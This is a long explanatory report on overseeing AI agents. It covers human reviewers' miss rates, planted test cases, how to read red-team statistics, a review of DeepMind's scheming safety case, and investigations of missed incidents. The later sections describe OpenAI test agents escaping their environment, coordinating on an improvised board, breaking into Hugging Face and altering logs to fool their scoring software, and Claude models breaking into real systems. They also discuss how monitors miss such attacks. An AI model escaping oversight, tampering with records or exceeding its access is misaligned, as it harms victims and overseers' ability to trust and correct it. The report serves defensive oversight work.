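The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read, and no radiologist reported noticing a planted case. Nine months after the last planted case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

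The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six readers later found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, so those images were not too hard to read. The false alarm rate was 20% in normal work and 27% in the session, though this difference could be due to chance. Under the equal-width assumption, these rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the session. The radiologists therefore seem to have been worse at telling the cases apart in normal work, as well as more reluctant to report a cancer. The two settings differed in other ways besides how common cancer was, but Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

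*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, a shift of about 1.8 times the typical variation between participants. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals were more likely to publish striking results, so the true effect could be smaller.

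The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A company that tells its reviewers each time that an action was harmless might therefore make them more likely to pass the next attack. But most reviewers get no such feedback, so some of the laboratory results may exaggerate what happens at work.

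If the rarity of attacks mainly raises reviewers' threshold for flagging an action, the company can partly compensate by asking them to escalate anything doubtful to a colleague. This will produce more false alarms. At the radiologists' false-alarm rate of 20%, a reviewer who reads 100 actions a day would escalate about 20 harmless ones. That is manageable if the colleague only takes a second look, but not if each escalation halts the agent.

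Reviewers who read a random sample have a harder task, because fewer than one in 10,000 of those actions is an attack. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. If the reviewers overlooked half of the attacks they read, the team would find one every four months instead of every two.

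All of these experiments used images, and most used students or other volunteers. Reading a code change is a different task, so the 30% miss rate is only a rough guide to how a software reviewer would do. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites much higher miss rates, up to 95%, among baggage screeners.

### Planted cases as a remedy

Airports already plant test cases in daily work. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds the image of a weapon or bomb to the screener's view of a real suitcase and tells the screener straight away when they find it. Screeners who do poorly over a month have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets also makes people better at finding the real ones.

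The participants, all students, searched for a letter among similar letters. In one experiment, they found 68.0% of the real targets when no extra targets were planted and 75.6% when some were, and false alarms did not rise significantly. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os but the planted targets were all one letter, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the planted targets, which may explain why. If a company plants only fake data leaks, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting leaks but not sabotage.

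In the last experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, when participants couldn't tell them from real ones, apparently because they made targets seem more common. But it took enough planted cases to make targets appear in 25% to 40% of trials, compared with the 1% or 2% that reviewers see in the running example. Five planted cases a day would be enough to measure the reviewers' performance but perhaps not to improve it.

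Chen and Howe's results are less encouraging. They compared planted cases with double screening, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. With planted cases, only one person read each real image, and extra images that always held a target kept the workload the same. These extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

In both of Chen and Howe's experiments, planted cases probably led to more hits and more false alarms. The first experiment used letters and gave weak evidence of a higher d′, a measure of how well people tell targets from non-targets. The second used blurred discs that resembled tumours. In that experiment, d′ did not improve, and false alarms almost tripled to about 20%. The participants were mostly students, and Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

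The two studies can both be right. Becker and colleagues used targets that were easy to recognise once seen, so people gained by searching more carefully. Chen and Howe's discs were hard to tell from the background even when people looked straight at them, so people who became more willing to report a target also made more mistakes. Reviewing much of a coding agent's work is probably more like looking for the discs, because a reviewer can read a whole code change and still not know whether it is harmful. Measuring reviewers' performance is therefore a better reason to plant cases than improving it. Evans and colleagues also suggested routinely planting mammograms to audit a screening service.

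The hospital study kept planted cases from becoming official reports, and told radiologists that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. A company would likewise have to step in before a reviewer halted the agent over a fake attack, and keep a list of the fakes so that nobody later counted them as real.

### The monitor's score and the reviewer's workload

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves. People overlook problems that the system missed, and sometimes follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In the running example, a middling score beside an action is, in effect, a sign to the reviewer that the action is probably fine. Someone reading the random sample also knows that the monitor has already passed everything in it.

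This makes the human review less independent than it looks. Reviewers are most likely to miss attacks that scored just above the threshold, because they see a weak warning and read less carefully. The company can hide the scores, shuffle the queue and mix the random sample in with the flagged actions, so that reviewers have to judge each action on its merits. But a reviewer may be unable to follow a complicated change without the monitor's explanation of what looked wrong, so the company can show the explanation after the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. It can test whether the scores mislead its reviewers by planting the same kind of attack with a high score on some days and a low one on others.

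If a review takes five minutes, 100 reviews fill one person's working day. Assigning that person 200 reviews a day halves the time for each and may cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic described. More time does not necessarily improve reviews, though. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which longer mandatory searches did not reduce misses in a difficult task, and Caruso and colleagues found that time limits made no significant difference to the low-prevalence effect. The company should measure how well its reviewers perform at different workloads before assuming that more reviews provide more protection.

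### Multiply the stages

An attack is caught only if the monitor flags it and reviewers then recognise it, so the company multiplies both rates. If the monitor flags 14% of attacks and reviewers overlook 30% of those, they recognise 0.14 × 0.70, or about 10%, of all attacks.

The 30% has to come from attacks the monitor would flag. These are likely to be the more blatant ones, so testing a reviewer on every kind of planted attack may understate how well they do their actual job. To avoid this, the company can run the planted attacks through the monitor first and count only those that score above the threshold.

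The company can also use multiplication to compare ways of spending the same review time. The recognition rates in the table are assumptions, except the 70%, which comes from the mammography study.

| Arrangement | Attacks the team reads | Attacks it recognises among those | Attacks it recognises overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 actions, one reader each | 14% | 70% | 10% |
| 50 actions, two readers each, with independent errors | 10% | 91% | 9% |
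| 76 real actions and 24 planted cases | 12% | 80% | 10% |
| 200 actions at half the time each | 19% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 actions, one reader each, with a monitor whose d′ is 3 | 46% | 70% | 32% |

Double reading does slightly worse even if we assume that the two readers' errors are independent. That assumption is generous, since Chen and Howe report that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. Heavy planting breaks even only if it cuts the share of attacks that reviewers overlook from 30% to 20%. That 10-point improvement is larger than the 7.6 points that Becker and colleagues saw in the experiment above. Doubling the number of actions gains nothing if rushing makes reviewers overlook half of the attacks.

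Improving the monitor again helps most, and it also increases the gain from better reviewers. Perfect reviewers would raise the overall figure from 10% to 14% with a d′ of 2, and from 32% to 46% with a d′ of 3.

The end-to-end catch rate is lower still, because a recognised attack can do its damage before anyone acts. If one in five does, the 10% falls to about 8%.

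## Test the arrangement with a red team and read the result correctly

The estimate that the arrangement stops about 8% of attacks combines an assumed d′, a miss rate from radiology and a guess about delays. A company can get better figures by having a red team attack the arrangement and counting the attacks that get through. Managers can still misread the count if they don't know what the red team tested and how.

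### What a test report has to state

Suppose the red team tells the managers that the arrangement caught 45 of its 50 attacks, or 90%. That should surprise them, because the monitors in the running example have a d′ of 2 or 3, and with 100 reviews a day a monitor would need a d′ of about 4.4 just to flag 90% of attacks. The red team may have used a lower threshold than the company uses in daily work, or made unusually obvious attacks. The managers can tell whether either happened only if the report gives the details below.

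| What the report should state | Why the managers need it |
|---|---|
| Whether the red team attacked the monitor alone or the whole chain | If the monitor flags 90% of attacks and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the arrangement catches 63% at most |
| The threshold and audit budget in force | A lower threshold catches more attacks but sends more actions to review than the team can read |
| The versions of the agent and the monitor | An upgrade to either can change the catch rate |
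| The red team's skill, time and knowledge of the arrangement | A novice with one afternoon may fail where an expert with a month would succeed |
| The number of attempts, and what counts as one | Fifty attempts may be variations on a single idea |
| How the red team chose its attempts | It may have favoured attacks that the monitor handles well |
| Whether the reviewers knew about the test | People search harder when they expect to find something |

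Testing the whole chain takes longer than testing the monitor, because reviewers have to encounter the attacks during their normal work. The radiologists in the hospital study missed far fewer cancers when they knew they were being tested. If the red team submits all 50 attacks in one afternoon, attacks become far more common than usual, and one attack can displace another from the day's 100 reviews. Submitting two a day takes 25 working days. A quicker option is to attack the monitor alone, measure the reviewers with planted cases and multiply the two rates.

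Published test reports often leave out basic counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Kaur discusses that result, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, as an example of unclear counting. Anthropic tried 328 prompts and judged that the model had responded harmfully to four. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but readers can work out only a rate per prompt, not a rate per response.

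A coding agent's attack may consist of many actions, so flagging 90% of the actions in an attack is very different from flagging at least one action in 90% of attacks. The report should count attacks rather than actions, and include how many the arrangement stopped before they did harm.

### How much 50 attempts can show

If the 50 attempts are independent and typical of the attacks that matter, catching 45 gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate of roughly 78% to 97%. The arrangement might therefore let through as few as 3% of attacks or as many as 22%. Catching 450 of 500 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 92%.

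Comparing two monitors takes more attempts than many people expect. The red team needs about 200 attempts against each monitor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that catches 90% of attacks and one that catches 80%. With 50 attempts against each, it would detect the difference less than a third of the time.

A perfect score also leaves room for misses. If the arrangement misses a share m of attacks, its chance of catching all of n independent attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

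(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 attempts, m is about 6%, and for 300 it is about 1%. Statisticians call the approximation m ≈ 3/n the rule of three.

Whether 6% is low enough depends on what the agent could do with a successful attack. If the true miss rate were 6%, an agent that made ten independent attempts would have a 46% chance of getting at least one through. At 1%, the chance would be about 10%. Fifty clean attempts should therefore do little to reassure a company that fears a single irreversible attack.

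Repeating a test until it goes well makes the result misleading. An arrangement that misses 5% of attacks has only an 8% chance of catching all 50 attacks in a test. But if the company runs the test ten times, it has a 55% chance of getting at least one perfect score, and it could then report only that run. Kaur recommends that developers settle the sampling plan and decision criteria before they start. The company should also report every run, and if it improves the monitor after a miss, it should test the new version on attacks it didn't use to make the improvement.

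### Fifty attempts may be five ideas

Red teams rarely invent each attack from nothing. They think of an idea and try variations on it, and if the monitor catches one variation it will probably catch others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of variations on each idea and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. A ρ of 0 means that the outcomes are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that all variations on an idea succeed or fail together.

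Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts, 25 variations on each of 12 ideas, and the arrangement catches them all. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the test is equivalent to about 88 independent attempts. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 3%. If ρ is 1, the 300 attempts count as only 12, and the bound is 22%. The correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering when a decision depends on the exact bound.

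The gap between the apparent and the real number of trials is even larger when the red team learns during the test. In Kaur's example, an expert makes a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Together they count as one trial, a single campaign, because a different expert who started afresh might have taken another path and succeeded. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is still 45%.

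The company needs both rates. The rate per attempt is closer to the risk from an agent that attacks without knowing how the monitor responds, while the rate per campaign is closer to the risk from one that can learn. Knowing how many attempts each campaign took to succeed also helps, since someone might halt a real agent before it fails 80 times.

### The average attack and the one an adversary would choose

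All these bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample. Kaur gives an extreme case. Suppose the arrangement misses one kind of attack every time, the red team almost never tries that kind, and the agent would use almost nothing else. The arrangement can then catch every red-team attack while missing nearly every real one. Making ten times as many attempts from the same mix may not help.

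Statisticians normally handle this by sampling from the population they care about. The company can't, because it has no list of the attacks its agent would make. Public safety tests have a similar weakness. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Harmful prompts would be expected to differ from ordinary use, so these might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

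An overall catch rate can also hide a weak spot, just as a single d′ can. Suppose the red team makes 50 attempts at each of six kinds of attack. The arrangement catches all 250 attempts of the first five kinds but only 20 of the 50 attempts of the sixth. Its overall catch rate is 90%, with an interval of about 86% to 93%. An agent that knew about the weakness would use only the sixth kind, and the arrangement would catch about 40% of its attempts, with an interval of 26% to 55%.

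The overall rate also depends on how the red team divides its attempts among the kinds of attack. If it had made only 10 attempts of the sixth kind and 290 of the others, the same arrangement would have caught about 294 of 300, or 98%.

Planning for the worst kind of attack assumes that the agent knows where the monitor is weak. An agent that doesn't know has to guess, and a wrong guess may get it caught. The true risk then lies between the average and the worst case, depending on what the agent can find out. A company can reasonably give the average some weight when the possible harm is small and reversible. For an attack that could leak every customer's records, it should use the lowest detection rate.

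That lowest figure is partly luck when the red team tests many kinds of attack a few times each. Suppose there are 20 kinds, with 15 attempts at each, and the arrangement's true catch rate is 90% for every kind. The chance is still about two in three that it catches 11 or fewer of the 15 attempts for at least one kind, a measured catch rate of 73% or less. The red team should retest the worst-looking kind with new attempts before the company redesigns anything. The measured worst case can also be too optimistic, because the most successful kind of attack may be one nobody tried.

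### Red teams that are too weak or too strong

An arrangement can get a perfect score because it is good or because the red team is poor. It can also fail against a red team whose powers no deployed model has. How much a result should change the managers' minds depends on how often the same red team would beat an arrangement with a serious weakness, and how often it would beat one good enough to stop the agent that the company actually runs.

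The ratio of these rates shows how much a successful campaign should raise the odds of a serious weakness. For a failed campaign, the managers compare the chances of failing instead. The rates in the table are illustrative, and those for the well-matched team come from Kaur.

| Red team | Beats a seriously weak arrangement | Beats a sound arrangement | A success multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by | A failure divides those odds by |
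|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 10 | 1.1 |
| Well matched to the agent | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Much stronger than the agent | 99% | 85% | 1.2 | 15 |

A red team's success rate can't be interpreted without knowing how strong the team is. If a weak team succeeds, that is strong evidence that the arrangement is unsafe, but its failure is almost no evidence of safety. A very strong team's failure is strong evidence of safety, but its success shows little, because a team that beats every arrangement it attacks will beat sound ones too.

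Kaur also works out how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose that deploying the agent with a serious weakness would be 100 times as bad as delaying it needlessly. The company should deploy only if the odds of a serious weakness are 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from even odds, it would need three failed campaigns by well-matched teams working independently, or 49 by weak ones. Hiring three well-matched teams would probably cost less than hiring 49 weak ones.

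The company can test its red team by building a copy of the arrangement with a known weakness and having the team attack it without knowing which version it has. If the team can't beat the weakened copy, its failure to beat the real one is weak evidence that the real one is sound. Kaur calls such a copy a positive control and writes that AI laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often the red team beats them. It is harder to measure how often the team would beat a sound arrangement, because the company would need one that it already knew to be sound.

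AI models can also serve as the red team, which makes it cheaper to run many campaigns. But a model pursuing harmful ends has a reason to do badly in a test that would expose its methods. The company can't rely on the untrusted model's failure to beat the arrangement as evidence that the arrangement works, just as it can't rely on that model's judgment of its own actions. It needs people or other models to attack the arrangement as well.

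A red team can be unrealistically strong because it has complete information about the monitor, months to prepare or unlimited attempts. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separately assesses whether companies' internal agents have the means to do harm, the motive to try and the opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. A red team brings its own means and motive, so its success shows only that there is an opportunity. A company that doesn't also ask whether the deployed agent could use that opportunity may spend its money on the wrong defence or give up a useful agent for no good reason.

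Still, a red team that is too weak is a more dangerous mistake than one that is too strong. A perfect score against a weak team gives nobody a reason to look further, whereas an overly strong team at least produces a list of weaknesses, and the company can consider whether its agent could exploit each one. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, October 2026) reported that a three-week test with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the patches.

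A power that no model has today may be common after the next upgrade, so a good result with one agent is weak evidence about its successor. The red team should therefore record which powers each successful attack needed, and the company should reconsider that list whenever it changes the agent.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Red-team results usually form part of a safety case, which is an argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

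DeepMind first claimed that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (some understanding of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining that case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering that breaks a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Each reviewer read the case alone before the group discussed it. They then listed ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for doubts that could overturn each step, and built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not support the conclusion. They set out to show that the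 system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias people have towards a case they wrote themselves.

In one counter-case, the reviewers found that the evidence did not justify DeepMind's assumption about human oversight. DeepMind's claim about stealth depended on people watching the model at least as well as companies watch their employees, so that only an exceptionally stealthy model could do severe harm. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could shut the model down. To support the claim that oversight prevents severe harm by humans, it offered little more than a short paragraph about how well companies had managed in the past.

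The reviewers answered with cases in which ordinary controls had failed. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Both cases show that a single harmful change can get past ordinary controls without anyone hiding it. Because both were accidents, they don't show how often oversight stops people who mean harm.

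Barrett and colleagues also doubted that models are enough like employees for the comparison to work. A model acts faster than a person, many copies can make the same error at once, and together they may produce more work than people can review. Companies have commercial reasons to relax the checks, and reviewers get tired or trust the model too much. These objections also apply to the running example.

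The reviewers made two criticisms of the tests that could apply to any red team's work. Eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to only about three distinct ones, because nine measured essentially the same ability. Outside tests of a model's behaviour also cannot establish the failure rates, on the order of one in a billion, that engineers usually require where a failure could be catastrophic. Showing a rate that low would take about three billion independent attempts without a miss, by the rule of three. The reviewers concluded that a decision with these stakes also needs other evidence, including how the company manages changes and whether someone has the authority to stop a release.

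The review has limits too. The reviewers worked mainly from published documents and did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm or that DeepMind's actual oversight was poor. They also judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. But Google DeepMind (2025) says it reviews safety cases before external launches when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, so the quality of a safety case can affect real decisions.

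DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply from the company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on monitoring and on the key assumptions in its assessment of loss-of-control risk. The reviewers had wanted more detail on both subjects, but the sections may not have been written in response to the review.

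### What a result supports, and who is at fault for an untested attack

The reviewers rated DeepMind's tests as moderate evidence about the behaviours the tests measured and weak evidence about what the model could do in real use. Managers can read red-team results with the same caution.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The monitor, tested alone, flags nearly every attack | A high catch rate for those kinds of attack at that threshold, but no claim about the reviewers |
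| The whole chain stops nearly every attack | A high end-to-end catch rate for those kinds of attack, with that budget and those versions of the models |
| A red team fails, having beaten a weakened copy | The arrangement probably has no weakness of a similar kind |
| A red team of unknown skill fails | Very little |
| A red team succeeds with no more than the agent's own powers | The agent could probably do the same, so the company should fix the gap or restrict the agent |
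| A red team succeeds only with powers that the agent lacks | The gap may become dangerous after an upgrade |

Suppose six months after a good test, the agent succeeds with a kind of attack that the red team never tried. The red team isn't at fault just for leaving it out, since no team can try everything. Blame depends on who knew about the omission, what they could have done about it, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

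If the report listed this kind of attack as untested and the managers approved the agent without asking how long another test would take, the managers deserve most of the blame. At two attempts a day, 50 more attempts would have delayed the launch by five weeks. That delay would be worth accepting if the attack could expose every customer's records, but perhaps not if it could only waste some computing time. If the red team asked for those five weeks and the head of engineering refused, the head of engineering deserves most of the blame.

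A red team that knew about the omission but wrote that it had covered every serious kind of attack would be to blame even if all its numbers were correct. The managers relied on its description of the test, and an accurate description might have led them to wait. The monitor's developer could likewise be at fault if it knew the monitor couldn't read part of the agent's work and sold it without saying so.

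Perhaps nobody could reasonably have foreseen the attack. Investigators have to judge this by what specialists knew when the managers approved the agent, because an attack tends to look obvious once it has succeeded. If the attack was unforeseeable, there may be nobody to blame for leaving it out of the test, though the deployer must still answer for the miss.

Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because the organisation takes responsibility for releasing the model. They also hope this will make criticism easier to give and receive. Naming the company makes clear that it must answer for the test, but it should still record who chose the attacks, who set the time limit and who accepted the gaps. Without that record, investigators may be unable to tell a reasonable omission from a negligent one.

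## Reconstruct a missed attack stage by stage

After an attack gets through, investigators have to find out where. They can ask seven questions, tracing the attack from the agent's action to the last moment when someone could have stopped it.

### Seven questions

| Question | What a failure looks like in the records | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the action within the monitor's view? | The agent's or the victim's logs show the action, but the monitor's input does not | Whoever decided which work the monitor covers, or its developer if it can't read that kind of action |
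| Did the monitor score it? | The monitor could have read the action, but there is no score, perhaps because the company scores only a sample | The deployer, and the staff who keep the monitor running |
| Did the score pass the threshold? | There is a score, but it is below that day's threshold | The monitor's developer for the score, and whoever set the threshold and the audit budget for the cut-off |
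| Did anyone review it? | The action is in the queue, but nobody opened it | Whoever set the audit budget and the reviewers' hours |
| Did the reviewer recognise it? | The reviewer marked it as harmless | The reviewer, and whoever set the workload and chose what the reviewer could see |
| Did it reach someone with the authority to act? | The reviewer noted a concern, but nobody who could halt the agent received it | The reviewer, and the managers who wrote the escalation rules |
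| Did that person stop it in time? | The order to halt came after the harm, or the person let the agent continue | The person with authority, and whoever built the means of halting the agent |

An early failure leaves no record of whether the later stages would have worked. If the monitor never received an action, there is no score to look up and no reviewer to interview. Investigators can test the later stages by running the action through the monitor now and, if it scores high enough to be sent for review, planting a similar one in a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer approves it, showing the monitor the original action would not have been enough to catch the attack.

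If the company sets a fixed audit budget rather than a fixed threshold, the investigators need to know where the action ranked in that day's queue. Suppose the head of engineering in the customer-records case had cut the budget from 200 reviews a day to 100. If the leak ranked 150th, the old budget would have covered it, but if it ranked 900th, the cut made no difference to this attack. The investigators can also check where the same score would have ranked on other days, which shows whether the leak went unreviewed because the day was busy.

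Many attacks take several actions, and the investigators should ask the questions about each one. To leak the customer records, the agent may have searched for the file, copied it and then sent it. If the monitor gave the search and the sending low scores, but a reviewer looked at the copying and approved it, the company came closest to stopping the attack at the copying. The investigators should start by asking that reviewer what was on the screen.

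The last question is whether anyone could have acted before the harm became irreversible. If sending the file took 40 seconds and the team reads its queue the next morning, even a perfect monitor and an alert reviewer would have been too late. Investigators should then ask who decided to review such actions afterwards instead of holding them for approval.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

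In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

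| Date | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know that the board existed |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
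| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and added restrictions, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nothing that alerted OpenAI to the break-in | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day it connected them to Hugging Face |

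The answers to the seven questions depend on the monitor. OpenAI already used models to monitor its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, including in most of its internal coding work, but it did not run these monitors on the tests. For them, the failure was at the first question, and the person to ask is whoever decided what they should cover.

The security tool detected the agents' activity in June, and people investigated the alert and understood much of it. The failure on June 27 came when they had to decide whether to stop the test. OpenAI's account doesn't say whether the on-call staff underestimated what they had found or were unsure of their authority to halt the run. An investigator would need to ask them, because the first problem calls for better training and the second for clearer rules.

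By July 5, at least two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the people leading the response didn't know about it. In a company's records, this kind of failure might appear as unconnected tickets about the same activity. Each responder may have acted sensibly on what they knew. Whoever designed the handover between teams had the most control over this stage, and an easy remedy would be to search for earlier alerts about the same system before closing a new one.

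Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the break-in. The July 5 response interrupted the agents, but they regained internet access by another route within days. Acting on the late-May signs may have been more valuable, because the model that drove the attack was in training while the board and the internet access were available, and intervening could have changed what it learned.

OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's summary, published the same day, says they "should have". The difference matters for blame because, by writing "should have", OpenAI admits that the response fell short, not just that an earlier one was possible.

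Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, but Redwood Research's report of the same title (2026) lists the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. Neither period includes the late-May signs or the alert on July 19, and the investigation was mainly about the agents' behaviour. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of what the staff knew and decided. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones,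 or at least review the findings.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the software that scored their tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scoring software and monitors read. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of METR's report, says that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators should start with logs that the agent could not write to, including the victim's. OpenAI established its link to the break-in partly because Hugging Face, the victim, confirmed that it had already replaced some of the stolen credentials OpenAI had found.

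The tools used to read the records can be unreliable too. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with a model responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The commenter thought this may be acceptable now but would fail if the models were cooperating against their overseers. For the same reason, a company that doesn't trust its agent shouldn't rely on a copy of that agent to investigate it.

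### Anthropic's search for its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

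These attacks were missed at the first two questions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The two companies shared control over this stage. Anthropic decided how much to monitor, and either company could have checked the internet connection or read more of the logs. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the break-ins either.

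The same document describes a failure at the fifth question in Anthropic's checks on the tasks it uses to train models. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The record of a wrongly dismissed flag can look exactly like the record of a false alarm, so investigators need to reread a sample of the dismissals.

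An investigation can also miss an attack the same way a monitor does. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the 141,000 or so transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked some of them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered the missing set, which contained a fourth incident from January. More careful reading during the original review would not have found this incident, because its transcript was not among those collected.

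Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which cut the number to 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents, but no others as serious.

That result is reassuring about incidents of the same kind, but four is a small sample. A search that missed half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The four incidents also came from the same partner's tests and involved internet access, which the first scan looked for. If a model did something harmful without any sign of internet access, its transcript would be among the 472 million that Claude didn't review.

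### Monitors that would have caught the incidents

Both companies later tested whether their monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report adds that, in preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record tested.

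Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar tests, mostly on the first three of its incidents.

| Monitor | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitors for escapes from a test environment | Catch this behaviour reliably | Anthropic built them after the incidents |
| Classifiers that stop users from hacking with Claude | Would have blocked all three | They would have blocked the tests too, because the instructions asked for an attack |
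| A classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run | Would have stopped two | It would have blocked only 7% of the model's actions in the third |
| A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Would have caught two | It caught one of them only because the model wrote about the harm it had done |

Anthropic doesn't run the classifiers in the second row on hacking tests, because they flag so much of what the tests are meant to measure.

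The monitor in the last row missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. It flagged about 1% of the actions when the reasoning was included and about half when Anthropic removed it. In another incident, the monitor flagged actions only when the reasoning was included. A company could score each action both with and without the reasoning and use the higher score, but this would raise more false alarms and use up more of the audit budget.

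Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, could affect all these results. OpenAI says that for its review of past records, it improved its monitor's ability to find the types of behaviour in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the monitors it now uses include those improvements, their success on the same incident is little evidence that they would catch the next one. As with repeated red-team tests, a company that tries enough monitors will also find one that flags the incident by luck.

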